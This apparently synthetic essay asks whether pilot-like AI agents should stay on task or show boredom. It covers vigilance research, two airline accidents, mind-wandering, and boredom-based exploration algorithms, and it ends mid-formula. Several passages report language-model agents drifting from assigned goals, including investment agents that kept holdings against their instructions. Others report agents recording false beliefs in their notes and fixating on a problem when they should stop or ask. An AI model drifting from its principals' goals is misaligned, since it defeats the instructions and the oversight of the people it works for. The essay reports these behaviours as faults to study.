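# Should AI Agents Stay on Task or Show Human-Like Boredom and Distraction?

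## What would boredom and distraction mean in a machine?

Boredom is an unpleasant signal that the current activity does not engage the mind as the person wants, and it brings an urge to do something else. People who monitor automated systems often feel it because little happens during most of their working time, and wandering attention has contributed to aviation accidents. Machine learning systems can now do some of this monitoring. Their designers have to decide whether these systems should stay on task or whether something like human restlessness would make them better at the job.

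*In search of boredom*, Danckert and Elpidorou's 2023 review of the psychology of boredom, points out that robots replace people in work so monotonous that attention fails and errors become likely. A robot that got bored would therefore seem to defeat its purpose. Yet some AI researchers have argued that a machine may need a boredom algorithm to learn well by itself. This rule would make it value an activity less, or leave it, once the activity had little more to teach. Such robots would be "less efficient workers, but more independent learners". The choice is hardest when a machine has to learn while it works. A machine that learns in a simulator and works in an aircraft could, at least in principle, use the boredom algorithm only in the simulator.

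### The job and the machines that might do it

In a pilot-like role, an agent controls or monitors a system for long, mostly uneventful periods, and missing an event can cause serious harm. Examples include flying an airliner across an ocean at night and monitoring a power grid. "Agent" here means anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, including a human pilot.

Some artificial agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward that depends on the results, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent turns what it observes into actions, such as how far to move an aircraft's elevator at a given airspeed and pitch. During training the program has to explore, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain instead of using only those already known to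 work. Otherwise it would settle into the first tolerable behavior it found. Engineers can freeze the policy after training so that it doesn't change while the agent is in service.

A language-model agent is built around a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes one kind of agent as a language model with software tools added, so that it can run code or search the web. The agent chooses a tool, reads the result, and chooses again, often over hundreds of steps. Everything it works from has to fit into its context window, the text the model can take in at one time. On a long job the window fills up, and the surrounding software has to drop older text, shorten it, or start afresh. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues left agents on a simulated island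 for thirty hours and cleared the context every hour, so an agent carried over only what it had written into its files.

These designs leave different amounts of room for distraction. A control policy that receives the same dozen readings at every step may respond to them badly, but it has little chance to look elsewhere. A language-model agent usually has to pick what to look at next, and can pick wrongly. ("Attention" also names a component inside most language models. Here the word has its everyday sense: which sources the agent consults and what it spends its steps on.)

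### Boredom as a regulator

Danckert, a psychologist, and Elpidorou, a philosopher, treat boredom as a sign that a person has left a zone of satisfactory mental engagement. To be engaged, a person must at least be willing to make an effort and must act deliberately to get information or meaning from something in pursuit of a goal. In their account, the person has a desired level of engagement, monitors the actual level, and compares the two. For example, a first officer three hours into an ocean crossing expects the work to occupy her to some degree, notices that checking the fuel against the flight plan does not, and feels the gap as boredom. A colleague who expected a dull night, and was content with one, may do the same checks without being bored.

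Expectation is important in this account, and Danckert and Elpidorou cite an experiment that bears on it. Two groups of people each spent time in a room with nothing to do but think. One room was empty. The other held things to do, such as a half-finished Lego puzzle, which participants could see but were told not to touch. People in the furnished room reported more boredom. On the engagement account, the puzzle raised expectations that were then disappointed. But the experimenters had set out to test a rival theory, that boredom reflects the value of whatever one is missing. That theory predicts the same result, so the experiment does not show which explanation is right.

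Too much difficulty can also bore people. In 2025, *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*, by Trudel, Risko, Danckert, Elpidorou and colleagues, extended the account to cover this. They cite a study that varied the difficulty of a task resembling air traffic control and found the most boredom when the task was very easy or very hard. In another study, people played rock, paper, scissors against a computer and either won every round or lost every round. Those who felt either very much in control or hardly in control at all were the most bored. Trudel and colleagues concede that neither study measured engagement directly. If they are right, a crew could get bored facing a panel full of alarms that nobody can make sense of, just as they could watching an empty sky.

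Psychologists have other explanations of the signal. In the novelty-seeking account that Bench and Lench (2013) give in *On the Function of Boredom*, boredom pushes people towards new goals, even unpleasant ones, as the feelings attached to the present goal fade. The opportunity-cost account, which *Inattention over time-on-task* summarises, holds that boredom signals that people are giving up more and more by not doing something else. In *The Unengaged Mind*, John Eastwood and colleagues define boredom as the aversive state of wanting, but being unable, to engage attention in something satisfying.

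Danckert and Elpidorou think each of these accounts is partly right. They object to the attention account because operators of military drones report boredom even while they are attending to the task. A person can therefore be bored and still on task, and a ringing phone can distract someone who was not bored.

In *Boredom as Cognitive Allostasis*, Elpidorou breaks a regulator of this general type into components. Something sets the desired range for a quantity, a sensor measures the quantity, a comparator detects the difference, and effectors bring the quantity back into range. A household thermostat and its heater have all of these, so the loop doesn't require a living body. A designer who wanted a bored machine would need to choose which quantity to regulate. One candidate comes from Danckert and Elpidorou, who suggest that boredom depends on how wrong an agent's predictions are and on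 how fast that error is changing. An agent stops learning from a perfectly monotonous scene once it can predict it, and it can't learn from pure noise because noise is unpredictable.

Treating boredom as a regulator of behaviour is one proposed answer to the dark room problem. According to one family of theories, brains work to minimise the error in their predictions. A creature that did only this should find a dark, quiet room, where nothing surprising happens, and stay there. Boredom would give it a reason to leave. But the cruise phase of a night flight is deliberately something like a dark room, because crew and passengers want it to be predictable. An agent with this kind of regulator would be prompted to do something else just when the flight was going well.

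How much that matters depends on which effectors the signal drives. The same signal could trigger an extra check of the fuel state, a message to a human supervisor, or a change of course. In people, boredom includes an urge to do something else, but an engineer can choose what a machine's signal triggers. Danckert and Elpidorou call their robot less efficient because they assume the signal steers it away from activities that do not match its expectations. A machine whose "boredom" could only trigger another look at the instruments would avoid much of the dilemma, though it might also lose much of the independent learning.

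Trudel and colleagues propose that people adjust their desired range of engagement with experience, and that chronically bored people may have developed expectations that ordinary life cannot meet. A machine that learned its range could develop a similar problem. Simulator training tends to include many emergencies, because hours of level flight are a poor use of training time. An agent that learned what level of engagement is normal from such sessions might find every real flight insufficiently engaging. This is conjecture, but a designer could test it before using such an agent in an aircraft.

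Telling an agent that it is easily bored does not give it any of this machinery. Cloos and colleagues gave their island agents a file describing them as curious and adding "You get bored easily." When they ran five more agents without the file and with much shorter general instructions, they saw no clear difference in the range of activities the agents took up. Five runs could miss a modest effect, but the sentence about boredom evidently did not account for most of what the agents did.

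Whether a machine could *feel* bored is a separate question from how it behaves. Elpidorou thinks some future AI systems could experience boredom, according to the University of Louisville's *Philosophy of the blasé* (2025). He defines boredom by its function, so any system that carries out that function would qualify. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses the broader question of whether existing AI systems have wellbeing. A pilot-like agent that stops watching the altitude is dangerous whether or not it can feel bored or have wellbeing.

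### Four things that "distraction" runs together

Research on boredom often links leaving a task with looking for something better. *Mind wandering as an exploratory response to boredom* describes theories that boredom exists to detach people from what they are doing so that they can explore alternatives. The two may well be the same event for someone relaxing at home, but in a cockpit they need to be treated separately, as do two other kinds of behaviour that an observer could easily mistake for distraction.

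**Moving attention between sources that all matter to the task** is not a fault in itself. A pilot on approach reads the airspeed, then the altitude, looks outside for traffic, answers the controller and returns to the airspeed. Her eye movements might look restless, but the job requires them, and a pilot who stared at one dial would be flying badly. Switching can still go wrong in its timing, as when a crew spends so long on a faulty warning light that nobody watches the descent. A designer who penalised an agent for every glance away from the main display would make it prone to the same mistake of fixing on one thing and missing others.

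Attentional drift is any movement of an agent's attention away from its task that no event in the task called for. The familiar human form is mind-wandering, a shift of attention to unrelated thoughts, as when a captain thinks about buying a house while the aircraft slowly leaves its assigned altitude. An artificial agent might stop monitoring engine readings to reorganise its notes or read about the history of the destination airport. In a pilot-like role, drift is a fault by definition, even on the many flights where nothing happens in the meantime. Drift may have some benefit in people. Trudel and colleagues suggest that mind-wandering could bring engagement back to a comfortable level but worsen performance on the main task. A computer can also run a second job alongside the monitoring, which people mostly cannot do, and this is not drift if the monitoring is unaffected.

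An agent may explore in order to learn. For example, one flying a cargo aircraft might try a slightly different flap setting on approach to find out whether it saves fuel. This exploration has a purpose, so it is not necessarily a fault. Whether it is acceptable depends on where the agent does it and how much harm a bad result would do.

Free exploration can make agents better at a later task. After the island agents had spent thirty hours without an assigned task, Cloos and colleagues gave thirteen of them an hour to build as many five-block towers as they could. Eight built more than two, compared with two of thirteen newcomers. But the agents had also picked up false beliefs. One had written down that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built taller towers once the researchers erased this note. Such a mistake does little harm on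 an island, but Cloos and colleagues say that an agent should not improvise when driving a car on the road, and the same surely applies to flying an aircraft with passengers.

Freezing the policy weakens the case for experimenting, because an agent that cannot learn from an experiment takes the risk and keeps none of the knowledge. But engineers need to check what has been frozen. The language models on the island did not change during the thirty hours, yet the agents learned by writing notes and rereading them later. A fixed model with a writable memory can therefore still acquire new habits after deployment, including bad ones.

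Goal drift is a gradual departure of an agent's behaviour from the goal it was given. Arike and colleagues, who measured it in language-model agents in *Technical Report* (2025), treat it as a matter of behaviour over time under competing goals. For example, an agent on a flight might be told to put fuel reserves ahead of punctuality. After repeated messages about missed connections, by the third hour it is planning with a smaller reserve than it would have accepted at take-off, even though it has read every gauge on schedule and its attention has not wandered. Goal drift is a fault by definition, unless somebody with the authority to change the goal has done so, in which case the agent is following instructions.

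Goal drift can be hard to see from outside. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents take over a simulated investment fund from a weaker agent that had failed to switch to a new goal when its instructions required it. Most of the newer models identified the right goal and put new money into the right shares, but they kept the wrong shares the earlier agent had bought, even though their instructions covered the whole budget. The fault showed up only in what the agents did with the money, so neither a log of what they had looked at nor a question about their goal would have exposed it.

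## What do lapses of attention cost human pilots, and do they bring any benefit?

Psychologists began to study lapses in monitoring because British aircrews were missing submarines. During the Second World War, radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for the small blips that indicated German U-boats. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, yet they missed more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

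### The clock test

Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job. As Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face like a clock hand, one step a second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, so roughly one movement in a hundred was a signal, and the participant had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between.

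People missed more skips after the first half-hour and did not recover while the watch continued. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals during a monitoring task the vigilance decrement. Shalev describes the drop as drastic, but *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the National Academies Press, puts it at about 10% after 30 minutes, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories. Detections fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to a little above 50% in the other two. So people missed a good share of the signals from the start, and missed more as the watch went on.

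A half-hour break fully restored performance. Mackworth also had some participants listen for a telephone message while they watched. Waiting for it made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when the message came after an hour and told them to try harder. He warned other participants beforehand to be on high alert when a second display showed an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone, but the warning made no difference. The review concludes that a noticeable interruption helps and urging does not. That is plausible, though the telephone message both interrupted participants and urged them to try harder.

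Teichner (1972), however, pooled 37 studies in *Predicting Human Performance III* and called the decrement "more presumed than established". For stationary signals, he found a small loss that was essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which he attributed to tired eyes. He also complained that hardly any researchers had properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, which makes it hard to say how much their detection declined.

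### Seeing less or reporting less

Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to the problem in the early 1960s, separates two reasons for missing a signal. Sensitivity is how well an observer can tell signals from non-signals. The criterion is how much evidence she wants before she reports one. Researchers calculate sensitivity, written d′, from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

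d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Suppose an observer first catches 85% of signals and wrongly reports 2% of non-signals, which gives a d′ of about 3.1. Later she catches only 75%. If her false alarm rate has also fallen, to 0.8%, d′ has not changed and she has only become more cautious. If it is still 2%, d′ has dropped to about 2.7 and she is telling signals apart less well. Over 200 non-signals, a 2% rate means four false alarms and a 0.8% rate means one or two.

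Most observers make very few false alarms, so the data rarely show whether they become less sensitive or only more cautious. Broadbent and Gregory found in 1963 and 1965 that people became more cautious but no less sensitive, while Mackworth and Taylor found in 1963 that sensitivity fell. Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that it falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each with a remembered standard. In 1995, See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions and found lower sensitivity in most of them.

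Thomson and colleagues later argued that many such losses were artefacts, because false alarms that are already near zero cannot fall further, so growing caution looks like falling sensitivity. They asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals, and for one group they mixed in words for other animals as lures, which drew more false alarms. When they compared only that group's responses to targets and lures, people had become more cautious but no less sensitive. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that the artefact is real but not that it explains every loss of sensitivity.

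A third possibility is that people don't attend to the display at all for part of the watch. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe recent studies that fit curves to responses at different signal strengths. The first study found more caution, less sensitivity and more lapses. Later studies found good evidence only for the increases in caution and lapses.

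Software has no eyes to tire, but it could become more reluctant to report signals for the same reason people may. In one account, observers begin by overestimating how common signals are, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Similarly, a monitor that kept updating its estimate of how rare engine fires are might, after thousands of flights without a fire, require a great deal of evidence before reporting one, unless its designers also made it consider how harmful a missed fire would be. Keeping its alarm threshold constant would prevent this.

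According to the National Academies Press chapter, people who first practised with frequent signals did better in later sessions than people who first practised with rare ones, however often signals appeared in those sessions. Simulator training with many emergencies might therefore help human pilots detect them, even if it also changes what they expect of ordinary flight.

Not every animal shows the vigilance decrement. Dolphins kept detecting target tones for at least 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with one half of the brain at a time. Jumping spiders do show the decrement, and caffeine reduces it.

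### What airline pilots do in a simulator

Watching a clock hand in a bare room is much duller than most cockpit work. So Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist with an airline pilot's certificate, and Jonathan Schooler, who studies mind-wandering, put working Boeing 747 pilots in a full-motion simulator and asked them what they were thinking about.

In Casner and Schooler's *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), 18 pilots flew an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport. They had to cross one point at 16,000 feet and another at 6,000 feet and 250 knots, and could let the flight computer manage the descent or work out more of it themselves. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else related to the flight, such as planning ahead, or something unrelated, such as dinner. Each pilot answered eight times, for a total of 144 answers.

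Pilots did think ahead more when they used more automation, with 56% of their answers about the wider flight, compared with 29% when they used less. But they were no more likely to be thinking about something unrelated (18% against 21%). How the descent was going mattered more. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 21% of the time when they were on course to meet the altitude and speed limits, and 7% when they were about to miss them. When they had their hands on the automation controls, only one answer in 43 was off task.

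The 7% comes from two answers out of 28, and the pilots chose their own level of automation, so neither comparison is a controlled test. Casner and Schooler also think they underestimated the problem, because their pilots were busy and knew someone was assessing them. A crew crossing an ocean has much more time to daydream.

The second experiment measured how much the lapses hurt performance. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, recruited 16 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. Each spent three segments of about 16 minutes as "pilot monitoring", the crew member who watches while the other flies and whose duties include calling out when the aircraft approaches an assigned altitude. The pilot in the other seat worked for the researchers. He did what he was asked but volunteered no help.

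The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, and only one pilot made all nine. They reported off-task thoughts at 114 of 318 probes, or 36%. Unlike in the clock test, they did no worse on the last callout of a segment than on the first, and their minds were at least as likely to wander at the beginning as at the end. Sixteen minutes is short, but much of the decline seen in the laboratory has usually appeared by then. Casner and Schooler suggest that experienced pilots already know how seldom they will be needed, so they don't have to learn it during the flight.

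Pilots reported off-task thoughts 41% of the time when they were monitoring and 21% when they were nominally flying, even though the automation did most of the work and both roles consisted mainly of watching it. Being responsible for the controls may hold a pilot's attention even when there is little to do with them.

### Why interruptions made things worse

Pilots made 82% of the callouts that came due while they were only monitoring, but 42% of those that came due while they were talking to a controller or the other pilot, or setting up equipment.

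That seems to conflict with the clock test, where a telephone call improved detection. Another early experimenter, Jenkins, found in 1958 that a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Timing probably explains the difference. An interruption can refresh people for the minutes afterwards, but they miss what happens while it lasts. In the simulator, callouts came due during the interruptions, and pilots did not arrange their other work to avoid this. They were busy at 19% of the moments when a callout was due, close to their average of 22% over the flight. They could not always avoid the overlap, since a controller expects an answer. Casner and Schooler also suspect that pilots overrate their ability to do two things at once. They cite experiments in which people who were talking failed to take in what they were looking at, and others in which even a brief diversion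 made people forget what they had been about to do.

Pilots did seem to have some control over their own daydreaming. During an arrival, one altitude follows another with little pause. During an approach, they often have to wait for the controller's next instruction. The link between thoughts and callouts reversed between the two phases:

| Thoughts at the next probe | Callouts made on arrival | Callouts made on approach |
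|---|---|---|
| On task | 53 of 58 (91%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| Off task | 15 of 22 (68%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |

Casner and Schooler read this as evidence that pilots saved their daydreams for gaps when they could, but daydreamed even without them. The timing of the off-task thoughts fits this reading, since 84% of those on approach fell in a gap, compared with 39% of those on arrival. But the probe came after the callout, so pilots on approach may have started daydreaming only after making the callout, when they had finished a job and could relax. The numbers are also small, and thoughts reported before a callout did not predict whether the pilot would make it.

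Interruptions, daydreams or both accounted for 23 of the 35 misses, leaving 12 unexplained. Lapses of attention may also weaken pilots' skills over time. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills Among Airline Pilots*, found that pilots could still scan instruments and handle the aircraft well, but had more trouble recognising a failed instrument or keeping track of their position without a map display. Their performance on these mental tasks was related to how often their thoughts wandered from the flight while automation was in use. Daydreaming may let these skills decay, or pilots with weaker skills may daydream more.

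Casner told Leachman, who reported on the 2015 study for the University of California, that monitoring is "a job for a robot, not a human being". The results give good reason to doubt that people monitor reliably, but they are weaker evidence that robots would, because a monitor that never daydreams can still look at the wrong thing.

### Flights 188 and 401

On October 21, 2009, Northwest Airlines Flight 188 was flying from San Diego to Minneapolis on autopilot when its two pilots got out their laptops and began discussing the airline's new crew-scheduling system. For more than an hour they answered no radio calls, and they flew more than 100 miles past Minneapolis. They realised where they were when a flight attendant called to ask about the arrival time, and they turned back and landed safely. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the pilots had stopped monitoring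 the radio, the instruments and the flight's progress because conversation and activities unrelated to the flight had distracted them.

The pilots' attention drifted for a long time. The autopilot kept the aircraft level, so they had no physical cue that they should have started descending.

Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was approaching Miami on the night of December 29, 1972, when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down failed to come on because its bulb had burned out. The crew broke off the landing, set the autopilot to hold 2,000 feet and worked on the problem. The captain told the flight engineer to climb down below the cockpit and look at the wheel. Somebody probably pushed against the control column, which released the altitude hold, and the aircraft began to descend gently. A chime sounded to warn that it had left its altitude, but nobody in the cockpit remarked on it. The aircraft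 flew into the Everglades, and about a hundred people died.

The NTSB blamed the crash of Flight 401 on the crew's failure to watch the instruments during the last four minutes and their preoccupation with the light. The crew were working hard on a real problem with the aircraft, not bored or daydreaming, and could have honestly told a supervisor that they were on task. But nobody had the job of watching the altitude at that moment. Their fixation resembles that of some AI agents, which keep working on a problem when they should stop or ask.

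A designer could prevent a failure like Flight 188's by keeping an agent away from anything unrelated to the flight. That would not have helped Flight 401, and an agent with a strong drive to finish its current task might be more prone to that kind of failure. Both crews missed alerts, repeated calls from controllers on Flight 188 and a chime on Flight 401. An agent therefore needs warnings that its current activity cannot override.

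According to Casner and Schooler, airlines responded to Flight 401 by making monitoring an explicit duty. The airlines gave one pilot primary responsibility for flying and the other for monitoring, with callouts at set altitudes. In the simulator, experienced pilots missed a quarter of these callouts.

### What people may gain from mind-wandering

People spend about 30% of their waking lives thinking about something other than what they are doing, and it would be strange if this had no benefit. *The Costs and Benefits of Mind-Wandering* (Shelat and Schooler, 2026) reviews the evidence since 2013 on both.

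Lapses of attention do fairly clear harm. In one experiment, people followed a bouncing ball with a computer mouse while watching for occasional odd targets. When their minds wandered, they tracked the ball less accurately, missed more of the targets and were slower to respond to the rest. Drivers whose minds are wandering brake later, drive faster and follow the car in front more closely. People also remember less of what was in front of them while their minds wandered. Inattention can also spread. Students who watched an online lecture beside recordings of inattentive classmates reported more off-task thoughts than students whose classmates looked attentive. If the same happens between two pilots, the second pilot protects less against the first pilot's lapses than he appears to.

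The best-supported benefit relevant here may be that mind wandering helps consolidate new memories, making them stable. In a 2023 experiment, Girardeau and colleagues gave people a list of errands, such as buying a plant at the florist's, then kept them busy with an easy or a demanding task. People whose minds wandered more during the task were better at remembering the errands when they later had to carry them out in a virtual city. In a study by Nicosia and Balota, reminders of earlier material helped most when people had actually thought back to it, so the benefit may come from accidental rehearsal. Shelat and Schooler call the evidence far from conclusive, and some wandering thoughts, such as brooding, may do harm.

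Mind-wandering may also help people pick up hidden patterns. Vékony and colleagues (2025) had people respond to targets that followed a sequence with hidden probabilities. People were less accurate when their minds wandered, but they seemed to absorb the pattern more efficiently. Simor and colleagues found the same and also recorded slow, sleep-like brain waves during mind-wandering. But of two earlier studies of sequence learning, one found that mind-wandering did harm and the other found no effect. Both used fixed sequences, which might explain the different results, but nobody has tested this directly.

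The evidence that mind-wandering offers relief from repetition is narrow. If people see a word many times in a row, it starts to lose its meaning, and they no longer respond faster to a related word that follows. Mooneyham and Schooler found in 2016 that this happened to people who were concentrating but not to people whose minds had wandered. They got a similar result in a second experiment, which used missed responses as a sign of inattention. Nobody in these experiments had to catch a rare fault, so they are only weak evidence that mind-wandering improves monitoring.

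Shelat and Schooler describe another benefit, for small decisions. People who let their minds wander until they felt drawn to a poster were as happy with their choice as people who had thought carefully. This seems to have little use in a cockpit.

### Which of these benefits a machine could have

The benefit to memory comes after learning, so a machine would not need to daydream in flight to get it. An aircraft can record every reading and action. Engineers can train a copy of the agent on those records overnight, going over rare or difficult moments as often as they like, and test the copy before it flies. Reinforcement-learning programs commonly learn from stored experience like this. Engineers can choose both the time and the material, whereas people have to rehearse in whatever gaps they have in the day, and a wandering mind does not reliably choose what to rehearse.

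Hidden patterns are a harder case, because people in these experiments learned them during the task and lost accuracy by doing so. A machine could mostly avoid that loss by saving the data and looking for patterns on the ground, or by running the search alongside the monitoring. Some patterns must be found during the flight, such as a fuel leak that shows up only as a faint relation between several readings. Looking for those patterns is part of the job, so a designer can assign the search explicitly and check that it leaves enough capacity to monitor altitude.

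Relief from repetition is the one benefit that would have to come during control itself, and whether a machine needs it depends on how the machine works. A frozen policy that responds only to the current readings gives the same response to the same readings every time, so it has nothing to recover from. A language-model agent might need relief, because hours of near-identical readings in its context might affect how it handles the next one. Irrelevant thoughts would only add to the text it has to process. Shortening the old readings or handing over to a fresh copy would be closer to the half-hour break that restored Mackworth's observers. Something else would have to keep watch during the change.

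## Why have researchers built boredom into learning machines?

A reinforcement-learning program learns almost nothing while it receives no reward. If it earns a point only for reaching the exit of a maze, it may wander for a long time before it gets any feedback on which moves are good. Researchers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the program generates whenever it encounters something new or instructive. This reward falls as an activity becomes familiar, which produces artificial boredom.

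The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, proposed the two together. He pointed out that they need no separate mechanism, because the learning procedure used for ordinary goals also works for this reward. One part of each controller chose actions, and the other, the world model, learned to predict the controller's next sensory input from its past inputs and actions. The world model's errors roughly measure how much it still has to learn.

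### Why surprise makes a poor reward

In Schmidhuber's earliest design, from 1990, the controller earned more reward the worse its world model predicted. This makes sense in a world the model can learn to predict. The controller goes to an unfamiliar place, where the model predicts badly. As the model trains on what the controller finds there, its errors shrink, the reward fades, and the controller moves on.

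Noise breaks the cycle. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) divides each observation into a part that follows from the situation and the action, and a random part. More data reduces only the error from the first part. Suppose an agent can look at either a clock, whose movement it can learn, or a television showing static. In the invented numbers below, each look at the clock halves the error.

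| Look | Error on clock | Error on static | Progress on clock | Progress on static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0 |

From the second look onwards, an agent rewarded for prediction error gets more reward from watching the static than the clock. The static stays just as surprising, so the agent never has a reason to leave. An agent rewarded for progress, meaning the drop in error since the last look, gets no reward from the static and goes to the clock. After a few more looks, it gets almost no reward from the clock either and is bored with both.

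The problem takes its name from an experiment by Burda and colleagues, who put a "noisy TV" in a curious agent's environment and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. According to *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), the TV drastically slowed learning, though agents sometimes still found the task's reward.

Schmidhuber had switched to rewarding progress long before that. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes a controller that learns to predict which situations will teach it something and tries to bring them about. In an artificial environment with random events, Schmidhuber found that it could do better than controllers that trained their world models by methods such as random search.

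Progress is harder to measure than error. If a frame of static happens to resemble the agent's prediction, the agent appears to have improved. Hou and colleagues address this by training a second network to estimate how wrong the previous version of the world model would typically have been in the same situation. The agent's reward is that estimate minus the current error. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, this reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. Their agent explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents using rival methods. More than thirty years after Schmidhuber's papers, they still call exploration in the presence of noise an open problem.

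Learning progress in this sense means improvement in a model of how the world works. A pilot already knows how altimeters behave and mostly looks at one to find out how high the aircraft is now. That reading can be vital to the flight without improving a world model, so an agent that chose where to look by learning progress alone would stop checking the altitude once it could predict the altimeter well, which would not take long in level flight. A fault would produce readings the model did not predict and bring the reward back, but only if the agent was still looking.

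### A thrower and a catcher

*Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (Yu, Chang and Kanai, 2018) gives boredom its own component and explains it with a game of catch. The catcher doesn't know what the thrower intends and has to judge from experience where the ball will go. As the catcher improves, familiar throws become dull, and the thrower has to invent new ones to keep the game going.

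In the algorithm, the thrower is a policy together with a model that predicts the next state s′ from the present state s and the action a. The catcher is a second model that predicts s′ from s alone. The distance between their forecasts is

L = D_KL[ P(s′ | a, s) ‖ Q(s′ | s) ]

where P is the thrower's forecast and Q the catcher's. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one forecast stands in for another, and it is zero when they agree. Training the catcher to reduce L produces boredom, because known outcomes lose their value. The policy's reward is the reduction itself, L before the training step minus L after it.

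Suppose a machine has two buttons, one for a red light and one for a green. It has mostly pressed red, so the catcher gives red a probability of 90%. For the green button, L is log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits. If training moves the catcher's probabilities to 50% each, L falls to 1 bit, and pressing green earns about 2.3. Pressing red would have earned about −0.85, because the catcher now gives red a lower probability. The policy therefore shifts towards green. Once the catcher's probabilities stop changing, neither button earns anything.

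Yu and colleagues argue that curiosity needs boredom, because an agent that sought informative outcomes and never came to value them less would fixate on a few. They also argue that boredom fails without a reward for progress, because alternately training the catcher and the policy would then narrow the policy to a single repeated action.

They compared agents that had the boredom mechanism with other curious or exploring agents, judging each by how well it modeled its surroundings from experience it had gathered itself. The agents with boredom consistently built better models. However, the surroundings were deterministic, so the result is weak evidence about how the agents would handle a noisy television. The agents also had no other task that boredom could have led them to neglect.

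A bored agent won't necessarily explore. Yu and colleagues note that once the catcher can predict everything, the agent could just as well save energy by doing nothing. They also cite a study by Larson in which people who were bored with an essay but not allowed to leave it wrote less creatively. They suspect that boredom leads to exploration only when people are free to leave, which a pilot-like agent is not.

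Erraqabi, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Abstractions-Augmented Temporally Contrastive Learning*, used a "boredom term" to get an agent out of the corner of a maze. The agent earned reward for the distance it travelled on an internal map. Each time it used a route, the boredom term pulled the places along that route closer together on the map, so familiar routes earned less reward than neglected ones. As a result, the agent gradually covered the maze.

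### When leaving is the rational choice

These engineers built boredom into their programs because it helped the programs learn. Some psychologists think boredom helps people in much the same way, and that a well-designed mind would have it.

*An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* proposes that mental effort feels unpleasant because the mind is weighing costs against benefits. A mind can do only a few things at once, so whatever it does has an opportunity cost, the value of what it could be doing instead. Boredom, in this account, signals that the cost is rising. A common alternative theory holds that mental effort uses up a physical resource and that performance falls as the resource runs out.

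Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, wanted a more exact theory, one that specifies what the alternatives are and why their value changes. Their answer for boredom is information. They add to the reward Q that an agent expects from an action the value of what it might learn:

Q_VOI = Q + VOI, where VOI = Gain × Need

Gain is how much better the agent would choose after learning the result. Need reflects how often it expects to face the same choice again.

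Their example has two levers. One always pays 1. The other starts at 0, and its payout rises or falls by 1 each round with equal odds. After four rounds on the steady lever, an agent still expects the other to pay 0 on average, but there is now a 5 in 16 chance that it pays more than 1. Trying it for one round gives up 1 on average. The agent can then keep using it if it pays more than 1 and otherwise go back, which adds an average of 0.44 to each later round. Trying the other lever is therefore worthwhile if at least three rounds remain afterward. After sixteen rounds on the steady lever, the average gain is 1.17 per later round, so one remaining round is enough.

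Staying with the steady lever becomes a worse choice as the agent's knowledge of the other lever goes out of date, even though the steady lever is as good as before. The example also explains why Wilson and colleagues found in 2014 that people explore more in games with many rounds left.

*Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* links boredom to uninformative activity. In the study, Geana and colleagues had people predict a series of numbers. In one version the numbers clustered around an average that people could learn, in another they were completely random, and in a third the experimenters gave the answer away beforehand. As Agrawal and colleagues describe the results, people were more bored when they were learning less. When they could switch between versions, they spent most of their time on the learnable one, although they would have earned more in the one that gave them the answers.

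In another experiment, people played a game with two levers. Those who knew that an interesting task was coming next found the game more boring and explored more in it, even though they could not leave early and the next task gave them no reason to play differently. Boredom can therefore mislead people even if it is a sensible signal on the whole.

In a pilot-like role, an agent with a frozen policy has zero Gain from experimenting. But a gauge, like the drifting lever, may have changed since the agent last checked it, so a new reading can change what the agent does next even though its policy stays the same. Boredom that tracked only how stale each reading had become would keep the agent checking its instruments in turn.

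### A robot that refuses what it already knows

In *Skill Learning by Autonomous Robotic Playing using Active Learning and Creativity*, Hangl, Dunjko and colleagues (2017) gave a two-armed robot an explicit probability of being bored. One of its tasks was to pick up a book from a table, which it could do only when the spine faced the right way. It first felt how the book was lying, then chose a preparatory movement, such as turning the book 90 degrees. Practising an orientation it had already mastered wasted time.

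The robot measures its uncertainty by the normalised entropy H of its choice. For J possible movements with probabilities p₁ to p_J,

H = −(Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) / log₂ J

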